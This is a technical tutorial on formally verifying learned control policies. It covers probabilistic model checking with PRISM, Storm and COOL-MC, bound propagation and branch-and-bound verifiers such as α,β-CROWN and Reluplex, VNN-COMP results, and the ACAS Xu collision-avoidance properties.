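*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) names PRISM and Storm as the two main model checkers for these models. Both accept the PRISM language, in which the delivery robot's chain looks like this:

```
dtmc

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 2 = goal, 3 = failure
  [] s=0 -> 0.9:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.3:(s'=2) + 0.1:(s'=3);
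  [] s>=2 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule

label "failure" = s=3;
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain. Each command has a condition on the left of the arrow and the possible next states, with their probabilities, on the right. The query `P=? [ F "failure" ]` returns the probability of eventually reaching a failure state, and `P<=0.02 [ F "failure" ]` returns whether that probability is at most 0.02.

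The model checker turns this description into a full list of states and transitions, simplifies it, and solves the equations. If the model leaves the actions open, the checker can compute the highest and lowest probability of failure over all policies. If the highest is within the limit, every policy is safe and there is no need to check the learned one. The difference between the learned policy's probability of failure and the lowest is how much the policy could improve.

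A short description can define a very large number of states, because each added variable multiplies the count. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 to 9, and the state also includes the remaining budget, the year within a four-year budget cycle, the overall year and a flag for the start. That makes 10³ × 11 × 4 × 21 × 2, or about 1.8 million combinations. Most of them never occur, but the full model still has 156,579 states and almost 51 million transitions. A fourth bridge would multiply the combinations by ten and the joint maintenance decisions by four.

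Requirements about the order of events add more states. If a robot must visit the office before the break room, the checker has to track whether the robot has visited the office, which can double the number of states. Marzari and colleagues warn that for complicated temporal-logic formulas, the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

Model checkers can shrink the list. Decision diagrams turn it into a compact graph that stores repeated structure only once. For the board game of Volk and colleagues, a diagram with 946 nodes replaces a list of 44,954 transitions. Bisimulation merges states with the same future behaviour, which removes 95% of that game's states. Both methods depend on regularities in the model, which a neural policy may destroy by making slightly different choices in similar states.

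### Querying a neural policy in every reachable state

A neural policy over finitely many states is equivalent to a table that lists an action for each state. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) introduced COOL-MC, which computes only the entries for states the policy can reach. It starts in the initial state, runs the network to get an action, and looks up all the states that can follow. It repeats this in each new state, extending the induced Markov chain until no new states appear. The model checker Storm then checks the finished chain.

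This method runs the network once per state, so it never has to analyse the network's weights. In the bridge study, COOL-MC does this with a network that has four hidden layers of 512 units. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024), which extends the method to policies that choose at random, says that the method can handle a network of any size. But the policy must have no memory, and the states and actions must be discrete.

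How much the method shrinks the model depends on which states the policy reaches. In the table, "all policies" is the size of the full decision process and "this policy" is the size of the induced chain. The bridge figures come from Gross. The others come from a task by Gross and colleagues in which an agent had to avoid two moving obstacles on a grid.

| Task | States, all policies | States, this policy | Time to build and check |
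|---|---|---|---|
| Three bridges, 20 years | 156,579 | 27,856 | 51 seconds |
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 56 minutes |
| Obstacles, 11 × 11 grid | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 70 minutes |
| Obstacles, 12 × 12 grid | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | check failed after 110 minutes of building |

The bridge policy reaches fewer than a fifth of the states, while the obstacle policy reaches almost all of the one million (100³) possible arrangements of an agent and two obstacles on 100 cells. The obstacle policy does reduce the number of transitions, from 119 million to 29 million, because it leaves only one action per state. This reduction mattered because Storm ran out of memory on the full 10 × 10 model. Building the chain took nearly all the time.

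The largest reduction in states to check was for a blood bank that orders platelets every weekday. *COOL-MC* (2026) found that the policy reaches 5,209 of 1,684,220 states and has a 2.9% probability of running out of stock within 200 steps. The 200-step horizon matters because the ordering never ends, and the risk kept growing as the study extended the horizon to 400 steps.

Under the bridge policy, the probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55%. The full model was still small enough to check, and checking it showed that the lowest achievable probability is 0%. Gross cautions that the deterioration rates are partly invented, so these numbers describe the model and not real bridges. The chain also includes a fallback rule for when the network picks a maintenance plan that exceeds the budget. The simulator then takes the first available action in the list, which is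 to do nothing. The proof therefore covers the network together with this rule, and any deployed version would need the same rule.

The finished chain can also be used to find out why a policy fails. Gross suspected that the network neglected maintenance towards year 20 because the model does not count failures after that. He changed the network's input so that the year was always one from the last budget cycle, rebuilt the chain, and found that the probability of failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. COOL-MC can also label each state with the action the policy takes there. Checking for a forbidden action is then an ordinary reachability query, such as computing the probability that the blood bank ever places no order on a Monday. If the probability is zero, the policy never does so in any state it can reach.

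*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the method to language models. It describes each state in a prompt and reads the action from the reply. The models were small, with 1.5 to about 8 billion parameters. One took more than four hours to produce a chain of 17 states and exceeded the five-hour limit on a stock-trading task, whereas a conventional policy took less than a second on the same task.

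In another task from that study, an agent has to cross a frozen lake, a 4 × 4 grid, without falling into the water. Four of the five language models fell in with a probability of at least 0.96, compared with 0.18 for the conventional policy. The fifth never fell in, but only by staying far from the goal. Its chain has only four states, and any path from the starting corner to the goal in the opposite corner passes through at least seven cells.

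### Policies as decision trees

A decision tree stores a policy as a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, with an action at the end of each branch. For the braking car, a small tree might be:

- Is the distance at most 20 metres? If so, brake.
- If not, is the speed at most 15 metres per second? If so, accelerate. Otherwise coast.

To check a forbidden action, a program compares the conditions along each branch that ends in that action with the precondition. Here the only branch that ends in "accelerate" requires a distance of more than 20 metres, so the car never accelerates within 20 metres. This check also works with infinitely many states, because each branch covers a whole region. Checking the consequences of actions still requires an environment model, and over finitely many states the tree has an induced chain like any other policy.

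Engineers can obtain a tree by distillation, training it to imitate the network's choices. A proof about the tree is guaranteed to hold for the network only if the two agree in every state. If they agree in only 99.9% of states, the remaining states may be the dangerous ones, so the safe course is to deploy the tree itself.

Exact trees are often too large to help a human reader. Volk and colleagues tried to compress the best policy for their board game, which has about 22,500 states, and got a tree with 15 layers. A tree of that depth can have up to 32,768 branches, more than the game has states. The tree was this deep because the tests available for splitting states did not suit the game, and because Storm had chosen arbitrarily between equally good actions, which left no pattern to compress.

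They solved the problem by adding questions such as "does this type of fruit have the most pieces left?" and searching for any small tree that met the requirement, instead of copying one particular policy. Within a minute, the search tool PAYNT found a short set of rules that essentially picks the type of fruit with the most pieces left.

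## How a verifier decides a question about one decision

Most neural policies take continuous inputs, so no program can run them on every input. A verifier has to draw conclusions about a whole region of inputs at once. A network with two hidden units is enough to show how the main methods do this.

The network's inputs are the car's closing speed x₁ and its nearness to the obstacle x₂. Both run from 0 to 1, so the precondition is a square. The network computes

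- h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- m = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

The action margin m is the score for braking minus the score for accelerating. If m is positive for every input in the square, the car never accelerates. A violation is an input with m ≤ 0, so a tie counts as a failure.

### Interval bounds

The simplest kind of bound propagation gives each number in the network a lower and an upper limit:

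- x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
- m is lowest if h₁ is at its lowest and h₂ at its highest, which gives 0 − 1 + 0.25 = −0.75. The opposite combination gives 2 − 0 + 0.25 = 2.25.

The margin therefore lies between −0.75 and 2.25. This range is correct but does not settle the question, because it includes negative numbers. The lower limit is too low because it combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 1, which no input can produce. The unit h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when the closing speed is 1. Interval bounds allow the combination because they treat the two units as independent.

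### What a range of outputs can prove

Because a computed range can include outputs that the network never produces, comparing it with the set of violating outputs, here all margins of 0 or less, has three possible results:

- **The range and the violating set have nothing in common.** No input violates the property, so it holds.
- **The range lies wholly inside the violating set.** Every input in the precondition violates the property.
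- **The range lies partly inside.** The verifier can't tell yet.

The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines verification by output ranges so that it reports a violation exactly when the range lies wholly inside the violating set. This is a mistake, because a policy that fails for only some inputs would pass. If the constant in the example were −0.25 instead of 0.25, the margin at x₁ = x₂ = 0 would be −0.25 and the car would accelerate. Interval bounds would give a range from −1.25 to 1.75, which is not wholly inside the violating set, so the definition would report no violation. A safety proof needs the first result in the list, which is a much stronger condition than "not wholly inside".

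### Linear bounds

A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. It replaces each ReLU with two straight lines, one that never rises above the ReLU and one that never falls below it. Suppose a unit computes h = max(0, z), and the verifier already knows that z lies between l and u. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the following rule:

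- If u ≤ 0, the unit is inactive and h = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the unit is active and h = z.
- If l < 0 < u, then αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The first two cases are exact. In the third, the upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the lower line passes through the origin.

In the example, x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so h₁ = x₁ + x₂ exactly. For the second unit, l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper line is

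h₂ ≤ 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5

The margin subtracts h₂, so an upper limit on h₂ gives a lower limit on the margin:

m ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25

Both coefficients are positive, so the right-hand side is smallest, at −0.25, when both inputs are 0. This is better than −0.75 but still negative. The remaining error comes from the upper line, which allows h₂ to be 0.5 there, while the real unit outputs 0 and the real margin is 0.25.

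In a deeper network, the verifier works backwards from the margin. It writes the margin as a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, then replaces each unit with its lower line if the weight is positive and its upper line if the weight is negative. The resulting expression depends on the previous layer's units, and the verifier repeats the step until only the inputs are left. To minimize the final expression over a box, it sets each input to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive and its highest if it is negative.

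The lines for a unit depend on l and u, so the verifier must compute those first. It can do so by treating the unit as the output of a smaller network and applying the same procedure. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient, the basic operation in training a network.

The same idea works for other functions that have straight lines above and below them. On a stretch where a curve bends downwards, a line joining its ends stays below it and a tangent stays above. Products have similar bounds. For example, if a speed v is between 10 and 20, its square is at most 30v − 200 and at least 20v − 100. At v = 15, these bounds are 250 and 200, and the true value is 225.

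### Splitting the question in two

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the region and bound each part separately. In the example, the bounds are loose because the second unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others, so the natural split is on the sign of x₁ − x₂.

- **If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0**, the unit is active and h₂ = x₁ − x₂. The margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) + 0.25 = 2x₂ + 0.25, which is at least 0.25.
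- **If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0**, the unit is inactive and h₂ = 0. The margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.25, which is also at least 0.25.

The two cases cover the whole square, so the margin is never below 0.25 and the car never accelerates. Within each case the network is a linear formula, so the bounds are exact.

This is branch and bound. The whole loop looks like this:

```
pending = [the whole precondition]

while pending is not empty:
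    if time has run out: return "unknown"
    take a region R from pending

    look for a counterexample in R
    if there is one: return "violated"

    compute a lower bound on the margin over R
    if the bound is above 0: drop R and continue

    split R into two parts and add both to pending

return "holds"
```

Verifiers can split on a unit, as above, or cut an input's range in half. In the example, splitting inputs takes more steps. Li and colleagues describe a rule for choosing which input to split: take the one with the largest product of range length and coefficient in the linear bound. The first bound was 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25 and both ranges have length 1, so the verifier splits x₂ first. The table shows the whole run.

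| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Linear bound on the margin | Minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.25 | −0.25 | halve x₂ |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.67x₁ + 1.33x₂ − 0.08 | 0.58 | done |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.33x₁ + 1.67x₂ − 0.08 | −0.08 | halve x₂ |
| 0 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.4x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 0.05 | 0.35 | done |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.2x₁ + 1.8x₂ + 0.05 | 0.05 | done |

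The verifier proves the property after two splits. The bounds improve because a smaller box brings l and u closer together, which narrows the gap between the upper line and the ReLU. A simpler rule, which always halves the longest side and starts with x₁ when there is a tie, needs three splits. In a real network, the choice of rule can determine whether the verifier finishes in seconds or times out.

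Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. Halving the range of every input gives 32 boxes for a policy with five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² boxes for a small colour image with 3,072 inputs. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

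Unit splitting also always ends, because once the verifier has split on every undecided unit, each remaining case is a linear problem that a linear solver can decide exactly. Input splitting can go on forever if the smallest margin is exactly 0, because the bound may keep rising towards 0 without ever exceeding it.

A policy with more than two actions has several margins. For "the car always brakes", the verifier can treat each margin as a separate problem. For "the car never accelerates", it can drop a region as soon as the margin of either braking or coasting over accelerating has a positive bound there.

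### Exact solvers

Before fast linear bounds were developed, researchers tried solvers that work through the cases exactly. Each case fixes every unit as active or inactive, which leaves a set of linear equations and inequalities. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, can determine whether they have a solution. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, and Katz and colleagues note that solvers that enumerated them did take exponential time in practice.

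Their algorithm, Reluplex, puts off these choices for as long as possible. It gives each unit two variables, one for the value going in and one for the value coming out, and at first lets them disagree. The simplex method then searches for values that satisfy everything else, and Reluplex repairs the disagreements one by one. On the braking example, a run could go as follows:

1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0. The margin is 0.25, but the query asks for a margin of 0 or less.
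2. It raises h₂ to 0.25, which brings the margin to 0. Now h₂ disagrees with its input x₁ − x₂, which is still 0.
3. It raises x₁ to 0.25, so that x₁ − x₂ matches h₂. This also raises h₁ to 0.25, and the margin is back at 0.25.
4. Since the repairs are getting nowhere, it splits on the second unit. If the unit is active, the margin is 2x₂ + 0.25, and if it is inactive, the margin is x₁ + x₂ + 0.25. Neither can be 0 or less, so the query is unsatisfiable.

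In larger networks, the verifier can decide the question without splitting many of the units. Katz and colleagues found that this reduced the search by a factor of ten or more, which let them check the ACAS Xu networks.

Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Marzari and colleagues list it as combining case splitting with mixed-integer programming, and as sound and complete for fully connected and convolutional networks. A related tool, NeuralSAT, uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When a combination of active and inactive units leads to a contradiction, NeuralSAT records that combination and never tries it again.

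#### ReLUs as mixed-integer constraints

Mixed-integer programming is an older and more general technique for linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. It is useful here because a single variable a, equal to 0 or 1, can describe whether a unit is active. For a unit h = max(0, z) with z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the constraints are:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u · a
- h ≤ z − l · (1 − a)

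The two values of a give exactly the two cases of the ReLU. If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z. Together with h ≥ z, this gives h = z, and h ≥ 0 then requires z ≥ 0. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0. Together with h ≥ 0, this gives h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0.

The solver first lets a be any number from 0 to 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For the second unit of the example, the last two constraints become h₂ ≤ a and h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1 − a. Adding them gives 2h₂ ≤ x₁ − x₂ + 1, which is the same upper line as before. The solver's first minimum is therefore also −0.25, with both inputs at 0, h₂ = 0.5 and a = 0.5. Since a must be either 0 or 1, the solver then branches into a = 0 and a = 1 and finds a minimum of 0.25 in each.

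The limits l and u have a large effect on speed. If the limits on x₁ − x₂ were −10 and 10, the solver's first bound would be −4.75 instead of −0.25. In a large network, such loose limits make the solver explore many more branches. They also leave more switches in the problem, because a unit needs no switch if its limits guarantee that it is always active or always inactive. A common approach is to compute tight limits by bound propagation and then pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

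### Optimised slopes and split constraints

The verifier α,β-CROWN, from a group led by the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, uses linear bounds with two refinements, which the α and β in its name refer to.

The α is the slope of the lower line. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a correct bound, but some give a tighter bound than others. For example, the function max(0, z) − 0.5z, for z between −1 and 1, has a true minimum of 0 at z = 0. Replacing max(0, z) with the lower line αz gives αz − 0.5z.

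- With α = 0, the bound is −0.5z, which can be as low as −0.5.
- With α = 1, the bound is 0.5z, which can also be as low as −0.5.
- With α = 0.5, the bound is exactly 0.

A network can have thousands of slopes, and the best choice for one depends on the others. α,β-CROWN improves them all together by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing each slope slightly in the direction that raises the bound. It can stop at any time, because even a poor set of slopes gives a valid bound.

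The β handles the conditions that come from splitting on a unit. These conditions usually matter, but they did not in the braking example because both formulas for the margin are positive on the whole square. Suppose the formula on the side where x₁ ≤ x₂ had been x₂ − x₁ + 0.25. Its minimum over the whole square is −0.75, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but that point is on the other side of the split.

The remedy is to add a term β(x₁ − x₂), with β ≥ 0, to the formula. On the side in question x₁ − x₂ is never positive, so the extra term can only lower the result, and any lower bound on the new formula is also a lower bound on the old one. With β = 1 the new formula is

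x₂ − x₁ + 0.25 + (x₁ − x₂) = 0.25

The bound is now 0.25, the true minimum on that side. The verifier still only has to minimise a linear formula over a box, which is quick and needs no linear-programming solver. Each split adds another β, and gradient ascent adjusts the βs along with the slopes.

In a typical run, α,β-CROWN first searches for a counterexample by following the gradient of the margin downhill from many starting points. If it finds none, it tries linear bounds on the whole region, and starts splitting only if the bounds are inconclusive. Later versions add cutting planes, extra inequalities that exclude impossible combinations such as a switch that is half on. An addition in 2025 discards parts of a region that are already settled. Kaulen and colleagues report the developers' claim that this cut the running time by more than half on one kind of stability problem.

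### Why no method is always fast

Katz and colleagues state that checking a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. This means that a violation is easy to confirm once found. It also means that a verifier that was fast on every network could be used to quickly solve any problem in the class NP, which includes thousands of scheduling, routing and logic problems. Nobody knows a method that does this, and most computer scientists think none exists.

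The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts, such as "p or not q or r", and the problem is to find values for the variables that make every clause true. One of the competition's benchmarks uses the same idea. In the layout Ladner and colleagues describe, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The following construction fits this layout.

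Each clause gets one unit that is positive only if the clause is false. For "p or not q or r", it is

max(0, q − p − r)

This is 1 if q is true and p and r are false, which is the only way to make the clause false, and it is 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. The network's first output, y₁, is 1 minus the sum of these units, so y₁ ≥ 1 means that every clause is true.

The inputs could cheat by taking values in between. If every variable is 0.5, the clause units are all 0, whatever the formula says. The second output prevents this. For each variable x, it adds up

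max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so y₂ ≤ 0 forces every variable to be 0 or 1. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the network has an input with y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. The network has only one hidden layer, with one unit per clause and two per variable, so even a small network can be as hard to check as a difficult logical formula.

NP-completeness describes the worst case. The benchmark contains 100 such networks, with up to 100 variables, and in 2026 four tools solved all of them within the time limit. Training isn't designed to produce hard logical puzzles, so a learned policy is often easier to check than the worst case. But because the problem is NP-complete, an engineer can't know in advance how long a check will take.

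### Why graphics processors favour bound propagation

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it can apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Bound propagation suits a GPU because it consists mostly of matrix multiplications, as running a network does. The verifier can also take thousands of regions from the pending list and compute their bounds together. Li and colleagues say that α,β-CROWN handles tens of thousands of regions at once.

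The simplex method is less suited to GPUs because each step depends on the result of the last one, and different branches of the search need different steps. Li and colleagues say that case-splitting and mixed-integer solvers scale poorly mainly because they make limited use of GPUs.

A linear solver gives tighter bounds on each region than a single pass of linear bounding does. The GPU methods use the looser bounds and compensate by checking far more regions. This may not be worthwhile for small networks, and α,β-CROWN itself switches to mixed-integer programming for some of them.

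### The 2026 competition

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 edition of the annual competition. Its regular track had 3,373 questions in 24 benchmarks, and each benchmark was worth up to 100 points. The table lists the tools that placed first through seventh and the one that placed ninth. "Proved" counts the properties a tool showed to hold, and "refuted" counts those for which it found a counterexample.

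| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
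| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Vibecheck is new. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding assistant write it over two months, and it combines most of the methods in this section. Marabou was not among the ranked tools in either year, so the results don't show how it compares.

The ranking depends partly on the scoring. Bright solved more questions than NNV or CORA but finished behind them, because a benchmark with 1,080 short questions counts no more than one with 12. NeuralSAT would have narrowly taken third place without its penalties on that large benchmark.

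SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that shows how much the splitting adds. It searches for a counterexample, then tries linear bounds with optimised slopes on the whole region, and stops without an answer if they fail. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Counterexamples are often easy to find, and the advanced methods mostly help when the property is true.

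α,β-CROWN left 209 questions unsolved, and all but a few were about networks that process images. The organisers picked some of these for their difficulty. To build one benchmark, they ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 5% timed out. For one type of classifier, the share rose from 7% to 14% in a wider version of the same network. A policy that works from a camera can expect similar trouble, while one with a few sensor readings is usually in easier territory.

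### Choosing a method

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. In the competition, PyRAT solved 15 of 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 8 of 80 questions about the stability of a controller, where the network had 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 of the stability questions.

A better guide is the number of undecided units, meaning those that could be either active or inactive somewhere in the precondition. This number depends on the precondition as much as on the network. When the precondition is small enough to fix every unit, even a huge network is a single linear formula there. Nearly every unit of a small network can be undecided if the precondition covers most of the state space. Engineers can count the undecided units quickly by running linear bounds once.

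| Policy | Where to start |
|---|---|
| ReLU network with a few inputs | linear bounds with input splitting, or an exact solver such as Marabou |
| ReLU network with many inputs, such as an image | linear bounds on a GPU with unit splitting |
| Network with tanh or sigmoid units, or a property with products or sines | a tool with linear bounds for those functions, such as α,β-CROWN |
| Network with sign units, which output only −1 or 1 | a counterexample search, with little hope of a proof |

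The plain forms of Reluplex and mixed-integer programming do not apply to the third row, because they need functions made of straight pieces. Smooth functions are not necessarily difficult, since six tools solved all 72 questions about networks that combine ReLUs with sigmoids. On a power-grid benchmark with sigmoids and trigonometric functions, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 questions, but PyRAT solved only 40.

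Sign units are much harder to verify, because their output jumps and straight lines fit it badly. In the traffic-sign benchmark, which uses them, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of 45 questions, but no tool proved any property. An engineer who wants a proof and can still choose the network should avoid sign units and keep the network as small as the task allows.

Some tools also have modes that do not give proofs. NNV can fall back on a statistical method for large networks, and SobolBox reports "holds" after sampling many inputs and searching near the extremes. Its developer describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound. An engineer making a safety claim needs to know which mode produced the answer.

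## Checking that a neural policy never takes a forbidden action

A verifier checks one region of inputs at a time. To check a whole policy for forbidden actions, an engineer has to divide the dangerous situations into regions, run the verifier on each one, and keep track of what the checks don't cover.

### From situations to queries

The procedure has five steps:

1. List the situations in which some action would be wrong.
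2. Describe each situation as a region of inputs.
3. Name the actions that the policy must not take there.
4. Pose one query per region, which asks for an input at which a prohibited action wins or ties.
5. Record how much of the state space the regions cover.

For the car that can brake, coast or accelerate, with distances d up to 100 metres and speeds v up to 30 metres per second, a short list could be:

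| Situation | Region | Prohibited actions |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle close | d ≤ 20 | accelerate |
| Obstacle close for the car's speed | d ≤ 2.6v | coast, accelerate |
| Slow car, clear road | d ≥ 80, v ≤ 5 | brake |

Without the rule about the clear road, a car that always brakes would pass.

The 20-metre rule covers about 51% of the dangerous states, which is more informative than its 20% share of all states. A state is dangerous if the car must brake at once, which is the case when 12d ≤ v² + 0.9v. On a plot of distance d against speed v, these states fill an area of about 784, and the 20-metre rule covers about 402 of it. The rule d ≤ 2.6v covers all of it.

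Some policies choose actions at random, using softmax to turn scores into probabilities. Softmax gives every action a probability above zero, so these policies always have some chance of taking a forbidden action. The engineer can instead make the deployed policy always take the highest-scoring action, or prove an upper limit on the forbidden action's probability. If, everywhere in the region, some other action scores at least M higher than the forbidden one, the forbidden action's probability is at most 1/(1 + eᴹ), which is below one in a thousand when M is 7.

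### The ACAS Xu table and its 45 networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It can advise "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. Seven quantities describe an encounter:

- the distance ρ to the intruder
- the angle θ at which the intruder appears, measured from the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own
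- the speeds of the two aircraft
- the time τ until they lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The original system looks up its advice in a table. According to *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), dynamic programming produces a score for every advisory in every state of a grid. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give the grid's size as 120 million points. With five advisories per point, the table has 600 million scores, which take up more than 2 gigabytes. They estimated that a version smaller than 120 megabytes could fit on older certified avionics.

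A decision tree of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory than the table in more than 6% of states. A single 2.4-megabyte neural network did so in only 2%, but took 50 times as long as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues therefore trained 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine values of τ and five previous advisories. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had nearly the same rate of near mid-air collisions as the table, at 1.45 and 1.47 per 10,000.

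The system that Katz and colleagues verified is split into 45 networks in the same way. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, and outputs one score per advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas the version that Julian and colleagues describe issues the one with the highest, so a query written for one set of networks would be wrong for the other.

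### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Two of them show the range:

| | Intruder head-on (property 3) | Intruder behind (property 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ, feet | 1,500 to 1,800 | 0 to 60,760 |
| Angle θ, radians | −0.06 to 0.06 | −π to −0.75π |
| Relative heading ψ, radians | 3.10 to π | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Own speed, feet per second | at least 980 | 600 to 1,200 |
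| Intruder's speed, feet per second | at least 960 | 600 to 1,200 |
| Prohibited advisories | clear of conflict | all except clear of conflict and weak left |
| Networks checked in 2017 | 42 | 1 |
| Result | holds for all 42 | violated |

In the head-on case, a violation is an input at which "clear of conflict" scores as low as or lower than each of the four turns. The 2017 check left out three networks, which handle encounters where "clear of conflict" can be sensible advice. In these encounters, the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before the aircraft lose vertical separation.

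The other property applies when the aircraft has 100 seconds of vertical separation left and has just received the advisory "weak left". It requires the network to either continue the turn or end it, but Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither. The lookup table's advice for that input differed from the network's, and simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, so the developers planned to retrain the network.

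A policy can violate a property without being faulty. One property required that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of 36 networks, but Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rank "clear of conflict" last even when the intruder is far away.

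### From days to minutes

The 2017 checks were slow. The head-on property took about 11 minutes per network on average, and a property about distant intruders took 50 hours for a single network. Of 171 questions, Katz and colleagues proved 130, refuted 36 and ran out of time on five. The answered questions took about ten days of computing. Reluplex also used floating-point arithmetic, and its developers said that their steps to limit rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

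The 2026 competition used the same properties. It asked 186 questions, because it checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, and allowed 116 seconds for each, or six hours in total. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the seven highest-scoring tools:

| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved, out of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
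| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 |

Faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement. Better algorithms matter too, since SuperSimple, which doesn't split regions, solved only 92 questions. If all the 2017 answers were correct, the property holds in 9 of the 20 questions that Reluplex didn't finish or wasn't run on, and fails in the other 11.

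### What averaging does to a proof

These proofs cover a single evaluation of a network, but ACAS Xu does more before it issues an advisory. Because its sensors are imperfect, the system averages each advisory's score over several possible states, weighted by how likely each state is. Julian and colleagues also describe penalties that the system adds to the scores during flight.

Averaging can bring back a forbidden action. Suppose two states are equally likely, and consider only three advisories:

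| | Clear of conflict | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score in state A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Score in state B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

"Clear of conflict" is not the best action in either state, but it has the lowest average, so the system would select it. This could plausibly happen in a head-on encounter, because a small change in the intruder's position can change which turn is better.

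A stronger property avoids the problem. If one particular turn beats "clear of conflict" everywhere in the region, that turn also beats it on average over any set of states in the region. The extra costs still need a separate check.

### Limits on continuous actions

Many policies output a number, such as an acceleration or a steering angle, and a prohibition is then a limit on that number. If the car must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more whenever d ≤ 2.6v, the verifier searches that region for an input where the policy outputs an acceleration above −2. It doesn't have to compare scores for different actions, so an upper bound of −2 or less on the output over that region proves the property.

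The right limit often depends on the state. A car travelling at speed v needs a deceleration of v²/(2d) to stop within a distance d. A constant limit for a whole box of states must be set for the worst corner. For distances of 60 to 80 metres and speeds of 20 to 24 metres per second, that limit is 4.8 metres per second squared, although the easiest corner needs only 2.5. Smaller boxes make the limits more accurate but require more queries.

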